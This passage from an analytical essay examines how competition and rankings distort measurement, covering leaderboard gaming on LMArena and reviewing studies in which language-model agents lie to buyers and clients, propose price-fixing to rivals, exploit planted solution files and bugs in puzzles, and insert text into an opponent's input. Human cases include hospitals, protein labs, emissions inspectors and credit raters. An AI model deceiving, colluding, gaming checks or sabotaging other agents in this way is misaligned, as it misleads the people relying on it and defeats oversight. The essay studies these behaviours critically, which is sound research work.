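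New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of a style that voters like and that adds nothing useful. In April 2025, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear that its entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The version without this customisation did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

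Developers can also train on the prompts they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival on a set of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objected that the win rates came from an AI judge and 500 fixed prompts, not from its voters.

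### The leaderboard in late 2026

Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several unnamed versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. If a model collected votes before its release, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with luck, but it doesn't meet Singh and colleagues' demand that every score be published.

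On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. With a 26-point lead, Carbon should win about 54% of comparisons between the two. A week earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points (±10) and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522 (±5). IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, treated the two Gemini models as tied.

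When the leaders are this close, very few votes can decide first place. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM on an earlier set of 57,477 votes. Removing two of them changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The researchers searched for the most influential votes, so losing two random votes would rarely change the leader. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 ratings to change the leader.

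### Why many entrants did less harm than feared

Older evidence from machine-learning contests is more reassuring. The website Kaggle shows entrants a public ranking based on one part of the test data, but awards prizes based on another part they never see. Entrants can submit many times, so they might fit their programs to quirks of the public part. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

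In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on language models by writing new problems to match GSM8K, the school mathematics test that Yu later used in the length-penalty experiments. Some families of models did worse on the new problems, but many of the strongest models did about as well as on GSM8K.

Large test sets are part of the explanation. If a program is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 cases varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. The luckiest of 1,000 equally good programs would then score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. With 200 cases, it would score about 9 points above.

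Entrants also share much of their luck, because similar programs tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two programs are equally accurate, and on 2% of the 10,000 cases one is right and the other is wrong. The difference between their scores is then due to luck, and it has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, compared with 0.57 if their errors were unrelated.

The winner's curse also matters less when entrants differ widely in quality relative to the error in their scores. If the error in the first table had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the winner among 1,000 entrants would score 3.40 and be worth 3.09, a gap of 0.31.

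However, both parts of a Kaggle data set usually come from the same source. Comparing scores on the two parts can reveal that entrants fitted their programs to the public part, but not that the whole test measures the wrong thing. If the answer key contains the same kind of mistake in both parts, a program that learns to reproduce the mistake scores well on both.

### Copying those at the top

Entrants in a public ranking can also see whom to copy. The agents in *Don't follow the leader* (Livan, 2019) change their behaviour to climb the ranking, unlike the laboratories in the simulation of bad science, which inherited their methods. Each of the 200 agents chooses among 1,000 actions in every round. For a researcher, an action might be a field of study. An action's payoff is its potential multiplied by the agent's ability at it, both random numbers between 0 and 1.

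An agent repeats its last action with a probability equal to the payoff it received. Otherwise, it copies a higher-ranked agent with probability *q* or tries a random action. The ranking depends on total payoffs so far.

Copying raised the agents' total payoff, which increased with *q* until *q* reached about 0.9. A random action yields 0.25 on average, while an action with a potential of 0.95 yields about 0.48 on average, even to agents with no special ability at it. But there are so many actions that nearly every agent has one that would yield it more than 0.9, and agents that copy the leaders are less likely to find theirs.

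Heavy copying also made the ranking a worse guide to ability. The correlation between an agent's rank and the payoff from its own best action peaked when *q* was about 0.3, then declined. At *q* = 0.9, the ranking eventually stopped changing, so early winners stayed at the top whether they had been talented or lucky. Inequality rose steadily with *q*, and at high values of *q* the bottom tenth of agents became poorer.

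The scores in this model record payoffs without error, so a more accurate measure would not restore the link between score and ability. But the agents cannot remember which actions suited them, and an action's payoff stays the same however many agents choose it. If the payoff fell as more agents chose the same action, they would have more reason to try others.

### Retesting, limits, ties and lotteries

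Organisers can correct the winner's inflated score by testing the winner again on hidden data. In the first table, the winner among 1,000 entrants scores 4.58 on average but would average 2.29 on an independent second test. Retesting only the winner doesn't change which entrant is chosen. If organisers instead test every entrant twice and pick the one with the highest average, the winner's expected true value rises from 2.29 to 2.65, and the gap between its score and its true value falls to 1.32.

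A second test helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts submitted to Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. A developer with a large store of old prompts could therefore prepare for some of the next month's prompts.

Limiting submissions gives a developer fewer lucky scores to choose from. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit such as three private versions at a time. If luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, it adds about 4 points to the top score among three equally good versions, compared with 10 among 27. But a developer could test three more versions the following month, so the limit works best alongside their other proposal, publishing every score. Arena's defence of private testing also has some merit, because when errors are normally distributed, testing more versions that differ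 in quality improves the chosen model as well as inflating its score.

Organisers can also report ties. Each model on the leaderboard now has a *rank spread*, from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow. According to LMArena, as the site was then called, a model's best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole range of plausible scores lies above its own. The site previously showed only this best rank, which favoured models with uncertain scores.

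Arena's table from mid-November 2026 gives an example. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 1,487 points, a margin of 4 and a rank spread of 11 to 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1,485 points, but it had fewer votes, so its margin was 10 and its rank spread was 9 to 50. The old rule would have placed it above Kimi K3.

If there is only one prize, organisers can draw lots among the entrants they can't reliably tell apart. Braganza suggested partial lotteries to weaken competition, but they also change the winner's quality. The table compares two ways of choosing from 1,000 entrants, using the two earlier examples. Values are comparable only within a row.

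| Kind of error | True value if the top scorer wins | True value if one of the top ten wins by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.29 | 1.87 |
| Power law | 0.65 | 0.77 |

With normal errors, the lottery lowers the winner's value by almost a fifth. With power-law errors, it raises the winner's value, because the very highest scores are the least trustworthy. A lottery limited to statistical ties would sacrifice much less value and give entrants less reason to game the measure for a trivial lead.

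## Language-model agents competing for customers, voters and contracts

On a leaderboard, developers compete by choosing which version of a model to enter. Language-model agents can also compete directly, by advertising products, running businesses or bidding for work. Unlike the sampled answers in group-relative training, these agents can respond to a rival, mislead whoever is choosing between them, or make a deal. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how agents behave when they have to win customers, voters, contracts, debates or games. All six found misconduct, and several attribute it to competition. How well the evidence supports that explanation depends on what each study compared.

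### Pitches chosen by a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. (Moloch, from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander, is a common name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source in every task.

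For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each chose one. GPT-4o mini played these people using short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked for misconduct in messages about 1,024 new subjects per task. The table shows the share of messages with each type of misconduct.

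| Problem | Qwen before training | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before training | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Unsupported figures in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
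| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the rate rose under both training methods. The exception was Llama's posts, where unsupported figures became less common. El and Zou call these figures disinformation, but the check detected only numbers missing from the source. One post, for example, reported 80 deaths in a bombing that the news article said had killed at least 78.

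Relative increases make some of these changes look larger than they are. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but that is an increase from 9 to about 15 pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. The number of Qwen's posts with unsupported figures rose from 17 to 49 after text feedback, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The link between misconduct and success is also uneven. Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version in 57.5% of contests after text feedback, but its pitches won only 50.1% after rejection fine-tuning. The pitches had become slightly less honest without selling more. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two differently trained versions of Llama. Training did make Llama's pitches more persuasive to real people, who preferred them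 in 520 of 925 choices.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average across both models and methods, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. Unsupported figures in speeches did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

These results show that training a model to please an audience can make it less honest, but they don't show that rivalry is the cause. Each message competed with another draft by the same model, and no version of the model learned from ratings of single messages. A seller with no competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate if that persuaded more people to buy.

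### Competitors who write to one another

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the company Andon Labs, usually has four agents run vending-machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and pays $2 a day in fees. Agents can see one another's prices, transfer goods or money, and exchange private emails. Their instructions are to run a profitable business, with no mention of deception or collusion.

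Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 of these emails, from 20 runs with 13 models. An AI judge looked for threats, manipulation and collusion, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together, these checks classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Judges from two other model families gave rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

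About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims. Most of these claims were about past payments or transfers of goods, and many may have been mistakes. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against their own bank records, and in 73% of these cases the agent had read the records within the previous simulated day. The researchers were able to check 131 of the emails with false claims against summaries of the agents' reasoning, and the summaries confirmed an intent to deceive in none of them. But the summaries can leave things out, and they revealed knowing misrepresentation in 69 emails otherwise judged honest. If false claims are excluded, the rate of misalignment falls to 4.4%.

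Collusion made up about 21% of the misaligned emails. It included proposals to fix retail prices or divide up customers, but not joint orders from suppliers. In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water.

Each agent's score was its own profit, which helps to explain such offers. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at low prices and would each earn $15 if they agreed to charge more. An agent rewarded for its own profit would gain $5 a day from the deal, while one rewarded for its margin over the other would gain nothing. Scoring two agents by margin would remove this reason to collude, but it would also give them a reason to harm each other. With four agents scored this way, two could still gain by colluding against the others.

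Misconduct also tended to be mutual. The odds that an agent's next email to a competitor was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if at least one of the last five emails it had received from that competitor was misaligned. This would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. The ratio was still 1.42 when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, so differences between agents don't fully explain the pattern. However, agents weren't randomly assigned to receive such emails, and a difficult negotiation could lead both sides to mislead. Accepting an offer to fix prices also counts as misaligned, so the figure includes agreeing to collude as well as answering one lie with another.

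More capable models were neither more nor less honest. Among the 12 models that had also run a business alone, the correlation between their rank by solo profit and their rate of misaligned emails was −0.07. Stronger models did not direct more misconduct at weaker ones either. The rate of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, but some models sent very few emails.

The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year, whereas they should have risen if competition steadily eroded honesty. The trend also appeared within individual agents, so the bankruptcy of the worst offenders cannot fully explain it. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably less honest, but agents short of stock sent more misaligned emails, though this link was weaker when other judges classified the emails.

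The 12 models earned an average of $1,447 in competition and $3,076 alone. This shows that rivals reduced profits, but the study did not make the same comparison for honesty. A solo agent has no competitors to email, but it writes to suppliers, as agents in the Arena do. Comparing the honesty of those supplier emails would be a fairer test of whether rivals make agents less truthful.

### Selection among agents that don't know the rules

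Competition can also change a population of agents even when the individual agents cannot respond to it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds, typically finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts.

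Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for errors but 1 unit for each token they wrote. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

A third group, the neutral control, had no payments or bankruptcies. The program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. The table shows averages over ten runs.

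| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the control, the program rewrote prompts repeatedly without selecting for anything. Claude also did the rewriting, and it may tend to add instructions that encourage careful work. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%, which could still be due to chance but changes how we should read the other results. Accuracy in the market with fines ended 27 percentage points above the control, a smaller gain than its rise from 37%. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy ended 57 points below the control.

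The agents did not know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have decided to cut corners. Prompts that discouraged written working, such as one telling the agent it was "a silent calculator", produced shorter answers. Agents with these prompts stayed in business longer and supplied the prompts for newcomers. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent. Careless methods spread in the same way in the simulation of bad science.

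Accuracy fell even though the market neither rewarded nor punished it. Accuracy and token use are what biologists call *correlated traits*, which change together because they share a cause. Here, writing out the steps uses tokens and makes the answer more likely to be right. Across 1,751 agents, their correlation was 0.82, and it was about as strong in the neutral control as in the markets. A designer who rewards one trait may therefore change another without meaning to.

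The two markets put agents under similar financial pressure at first. When errors brought fines, the average agent was 37% accurate and lost 215 units a round. When tokens cost money, it used 309 tokens per answer and lost 209 units. Both markets also used the same rule for copying successful agents. Changing what the markets paid for was enough to move accuracy in opposite directions, which supports the view that the measure is to blame.

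However, the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues does not show how much comparing agents with one another added to the harm. Only the choice of the top five compared agents, since bankruptcy depended on each agent's own balance. The neutral control removed both bankruptcy and the top-five choice, and the study did not test a market that kept bankruptcy but made every solvent agent equally likely to supply the next prompt.

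### Bids that the client cannot check

The agents in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did know that they were competing. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, a client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the second can finish in 10 days but charges $6,500. Neither bidder can honestly claim to meet both of the client's terms.

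GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o compared those statements with the bidders' true abilities and costs. The prompt allowed deception in some runs and did not mention it in others. The guarantee for advisers whose biases balance out does not apply here, because each bidder's goal is to win the contract.

Ying and colleagues tested how bidders adapt by letting an agent review a session and rewrite its strategy once. The next table gives the results for six models when the prompts did not mention deception.

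| Measure | Range across models before rewriting | Range after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

Most sessions already contained false claims before any agent had revised its strategy, and the agents revised only once, so the results are weak support for the paper's conclusion that deception emerges as agents evolve under competition. The increase in contracts won is also hard to interpret. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so the two sides' win rates should add up to 100%, but before the revision they add up to only about 8% on average.

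The results also do not show that honest agents lose. In a smaller test with ten scenarios, before rewriting their strategies, some agents received advice to win without lying. With this advice, Gemini won every contract and made false claims in about 40% of its turns, compared with 82% without advice. Deceptive strategies carried over better to nine new scenarios, where Qwen won every contract after advice to deceive and 67% after advice to be honest. But even the agents advised to be honest often made false claims, so the study does not show how a fully honest bidder would do.

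Letting rivals question each other made little difference. False claims still appeared in 80% to 92% of the longer sessions where bidders could challenge each other's statements. Bidders could point out contradictions but could not see each other's true costs or abilities. This fits the evidence from AI debate, where a critic helped only if it could recognise what was wrong.

Every bidder in the study knew it was competing against another agent, so the study offers no comparison with bidders that had no rival. The client's terms alone may have caused the deception. A lone bidder that needed 21 days would also have to lie to satisfy a client who insisted on 14, just as an agent may have to game the proxy to reach a threshold it can't reach honestly.

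### Debates in which the loser faces removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared competitive agents with less competitive ones. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the ordinary version, they simply took part in a debate. In the competitive version, the prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would get nothing and face removal from the platform.

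The tasks were to answer difficult factual questions, write research proposals and write persuasive essays. An AI judge rated the agents on flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration and personal attacks, and these ratings together made up an *over-competition* score. In a third version, a fair judge also commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

| Task | Version | Accuracy or factuality | Over-competition |
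|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Ordinary | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Factual questions | Competitive | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Factual questions | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Research proposals | Competitive | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Research proposals | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.27 |
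| Persuasive essays | Competitive | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive, with a fair judge | 0.36 | 0.71 |

The competitive prompt made agents much more boastful and aggressive, especially in tasks without a single right answer. It also roughly halved the factual accuracy of the essays, which is more direct evidence of harm than a change of tone. The fair judge restored some of the essays' accuracy but lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters converge too early on hard questions that called for speculative answers.

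When the agents voted on one another's proposals, they competed less aggressively, much as they did with a fair judge. Flattery increased when a judge openly favoured certain agents whatever they wrote. Competitive behaviour therefore depended partly on what the agents expected the judge to reward.

Groups of ten agents behaved much like groups of four. But the larger groups included six additional models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of rivals.

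The competitive prompt introduced a single winner, set the agents' interests against each other and threatened the loser with removal, all at once. The ordinary debate had no stated reward for doing well, so the agents may have had less reason to try to impress anyone. Some of the change in behavior may also be role-play, since a prompt about elimination resembles the opening of a story about ruthless contestants.

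### Threats without a rival

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the threat without adding a rival. Five models played Wordle and two other single-player puzzles, with access to files in which the researchers had planted shortcuts. One file contained the solution, and another revealed a bug that the model could exploit. Some prompts only told the model to win. Others promised a reward for winning and punishment for losing, or warned that the model's existence depended on success and that it would be replaced if it failed.

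The higher stakes only slightly changed how often models used the shortcuts, and the Claude and Gemini models even used them less often. Difficulty had a clearer effect, with most models cheating more on harder puzzles. Explicitly forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

This makes it less likely that the threat of removal alone caused the changes in the competitive debates. But boasting in an essay differs from opening a file that contains the answer, and Roth and colleagues ran only ten attempts for each combination of model, puzzle and prompt type.

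In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or sabotage the opponent by adding text to what the opponent saw. On average, the 12 models tried to alter what the opponent saw in 3.8% of their three-game series. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried this in 31.4% of its series, while seven models never did. In a separate test with five models, describing the opponent as very weak or very capable made little difference to how much most of them cheated. Both tests always included an opponent, so neither shows whether having one leads a model to cheat more.

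### The comparison still missing

The next table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | What brought success | What the researchers varied or compared | Did they vary a relative objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Being chosen over another draft | Models before and after training | No |
| Li and colleagues | The agent's own profit | Circumstances within the market, and profit with and without rivals | No |
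| Pilgrim and colleagues | Staying solvent and ranking among the five most profitable | What the market paid for | No; the control removed all selection |
| Ying and colleagues | Winning the contract | Permission to deceive, and advice on strategy | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Being the only winner, in the competitive version | Ordinary or competitive debate | Partly, together with a threat |
| Roth and colleagues | Solving a puzzle or winning a game | Stakes, rules, difficulty and descriptions of the opponent | No |

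None of these six studies compares agents rewarded for their own scores with agents rewarded for beating a rival while keeping the measure and the strength of the incentive the same. El and Zou's sales task could be adapted to do this. Simulated buyers would rate each pitch separately, from 0 to 100, and researchers would train three groups of agents on the same products and type of rating. One group would be rewarded for each point, another would be rewarded for each point of its margin over a rival, and the third would compete for a prize.

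Suppose the prize is 10 and luck moves each pitch's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the earlier formula, one extra point is worth about 10 × 0.28/5 = 0.56 to an agent level with its rival, so the other two groups should earn 0.56 per point to match. The training program should not divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, because that would undo the match.

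The main result would be the number of false claims in each group's pitches, checked against the full product description. If the measure alone causes false claims, all three groups should make about the same number, and letting buyers see the description should reduce the number in every group. If competing for a prize also causes them, the prize group should make more false claims than the group paid per point.

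The group paid by margin would provide a separate test, because it has the same incentive as the group paid per point as long as agents can't affect their rivals' ratings. If the margin group still made more false claims, its agents would have to be responding to the idea of having a rival rather than to the incentive, as agents may have done in the competitive debates. To separate that response from the effect of a threat, half the agents in every group could be warned that poor results would lead to their removal. Another version could vary the number of rivals while using the same model for all of them.

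Such an experiment would need to be much larger than the original if misconduct is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%, researchers would need about 6,700 pitches per group. About 500 posts per group would be enough to detect a rise as large as the one in Qwen's unsupported figures, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times for each group, because two models trained in the same way can behave differently.

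## Evidence from hospitals, laboratories and firms

Studies of human institutions provide some of the comparisons that the experiments with language models lack. Some examine markets that governments opened to new competitors, and others compare places where rivals are close together with places that have few rivals. In these studies, the amount of competition varied while the measure that decided who won stayed roughly the same, and researchers could often check the true outcome separately. However, agents did not switch from an absolute to a relative objective in any of these cases.

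### Two hospital markets in one health service

The English National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice, with opposite results. In 1991 the government created an "internal market", in which hospitals competed for contracts from the local public agencies that bought care for patients. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, measured the competition each hospital faced by the other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. They also used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. If competition affects care, care should have changed more over these years at hospitals with many neighbours than at isolated ones.

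Hospitals competed mainly on price. Buyers could see waiting times but knew little about the quality of treatment. Propper and colleagues measured quality by the death rate after heart attacks. Where competition was stronger, waiting times were shorter and this death rate was higher. The researchers conclude that hospitals cut the quality that nobody was measuring at the time, as the multitask model predicts. The harm may not have been large, since *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) estimated only a small effect on hospitals' death rates between 1995 and 1998.

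The second market began in 2006. As NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains, the government gave every patient a choice of five hospitals and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. It also gave patients information about the quality and timeliness of care. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) studied 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Where geography made competition more feasible, patients became less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

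The change in pricing matters because a hospital can use hidden savings to win business when prices are negotiable. Suppose it saves £100 per patient by employing fewer specialist nurses. If prices are negotiable, it could charge £100 less, and a buyer who couldn't see the difference in care might accept. If the price is fixed, the hospital can keep the £100 but can't use it to attract anyone, and it may lose patients if its published results get worse.

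Hospitals competed in both markets, so competition alone can't explain why deaths rose in one and fell in the other. Comparing the two markets also comes close to the test proposed earlier, of giving judges better information while the agents still compete. However, the 2006 reform changed the information, the prices and the people choosing all at once, so deaths might have fallen under fixed prices even without published figures.

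There are other reasons for caution. Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to a nearby hospital, so hospitals were not competing directly for those patients, and the death rate is only a sign of their general standard of care. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where other things may have changed at the same time. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both markets and questioned whether it justified the government's later plans to extend competition.

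### Races to solve protein structures

Scientists compete to publish first. The quality of a discovery is usually hard to separate from its importance, but structural biology is an exception. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and upload them to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which grades each structure by objective standards. One standard is resolution, the smallest distance that the experimental data can distinguish, which researchers can't manipulate.

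In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 newly solved protein structures to test whether competition lowers quality. They estimated each structure's *potential* by predicting how many citations it would attract, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand. About 10% of structures at the 90th percentile of potential were the subject of a late-stage race between two teams, compared with about 6% at the 10th percentile.

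The most important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein looked separately at *structural-genomics groups*, publicly funded consortia whose task is to solve a wide variety of structures. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to care about being first. The table uses Hill and Stein's estimates to compare high-potential and low-potential structures in each group.

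| High-potential structures compared with low-potential ones | University and industry laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from data collection to upload | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

If important proteins are equally hard for everyone, the last column isolates the effect of competition, and competition accounts for about 60% of the fall in quality in ordinary laboratories. That share could be an underestimate, because the structural-genomics groups may also care a little about being first. Within ordinary laboratories, the same lead scientist produced worse structures for more important proteins, so careless scientists choosing the most important projects can't explain the pattern. Controlling for protein size reduced the estimate by only about a tenth.

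The result for teams that were actually in a race fits less well. They finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the races they fear, and that actual races are a poor guide to those fears. A survey of 309 structural biologists gives this some support. Even for a project described as having only medium potential, they put the chance that another team was working on something very similar at 57%.

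The same survey provides the cleanest comparison because it varied only how likely a rival was. Scientists told that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told that one was very unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions such as repeating the key experiments. The answers are hypothetical, and only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several fields found effects in the same direction in nearly every field.

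A rival in such a race is like a deadline on an unknown date, and a funding agency that set an early deadline might cause the same rush. The penalty for losing is also smaller than it would be in a pure contest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that losers get less attention than winners but are only 2.6% less likely to publish.

Speed also has value, because other scientists can start using a structure sooner. Later teams have re-solved many of the rushed structures, recovering about three quarters of the lost quality. But they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

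### Inspectors whose customers want a pass

Buyers in the hospital market presumably wanted patients to survive, but drivers who bring an old car to an emissions test mostly want it to pass, and the pollution affects everyone else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 licensed stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations had to compete in other ways. Most also sold repairs, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

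Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points from an average of 93%, or about one extra pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise fail. Over four years, this implies at least 39,000 passes that would not have happened if every station had been alone in its area.

Three comparisons suggest that stations were bending the rules to keep customers:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police force's cars, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby.
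- The rules made it easier to manipulate tests of cars built before 2001. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of those cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
- Stations in their first year, which had few loyal customers, responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones.

Even so, stations choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues say that their results can't definitively establish cause and effect.

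Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, had a better source of variation, because the Chilean government decides when a new car inspection company may enter a local market. It let new companies into 13 markets outside the capital between 2015 and 2024. Inspection stations in Chile may not repair cars or advertise. The researchers took cars at least ten years old and compared the same car at the same station before and after a competitor arrived.

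A new competitor raised the pass rate for emissions by about 5 percentage points from a base of 90%, halving the number of rejections. Pass rates began to rise about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for leniency in advance. Almost all the increase came when a market went from one company to two. Further companies added little, and there was some sign that the effect reversed when there were many companies.

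This helps explain why the effect in New York was so small. Most drivers there could already choose among many stations, including some more than 0.2 miles away, so one more made little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied a similar method to Santiago, which also has many stations, they found no clear effect. A study that measures the effect of adding a tenth rival may therefore miss most of the harm that competition does.

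This explanation differs from the earlier example of two agents competing for a prize, in which gaming was better whatever the rival did. Two stations that share a fixed number of drivers are both better off if both stay honest, because a station that passes bad cars risks losing its licence. But an honest station loses customers if the other is lenient. Each station's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and in Chile the result was leniency.

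The Chilean study draws on only thirteen markets, and its estimated rise in pass rates is smaller and less precise if the analysis leaves out each station's long-term trend. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived, but this estimate comes from only seven markets with new competitors and has a wide margin of error, and the increase faded after two years.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

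Companies that issue bonds pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to default. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting defaults.

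The last two findings matter because higher ratings alone could mean that companies had become safer, in which case the ratings should have predicted defaults as accurately as before. The main doubt is why Fitch grew where and when it did. If it won business mainly in industries where defaults were becoming harder to predict, ratings there would have become less accurate even without Fitch.

Patterson (2014), in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*, argues that competition among credit-rating agencies failed only if its purpose was to produce accurate ratings. Issuers pay for the ratings and want high ones, which competition gave them.

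Competition can also inflate a measure without changing who benefits. Bennett and colleagues describe earlier research on American liver-transplant centres, which moved their patients up the waiting list by admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily. Centres with more competitors did this more. But because rival centres responded in the same way, livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest. The measure of illness became less accurate, with little net effect on patients' health.

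### Assigning competition at random

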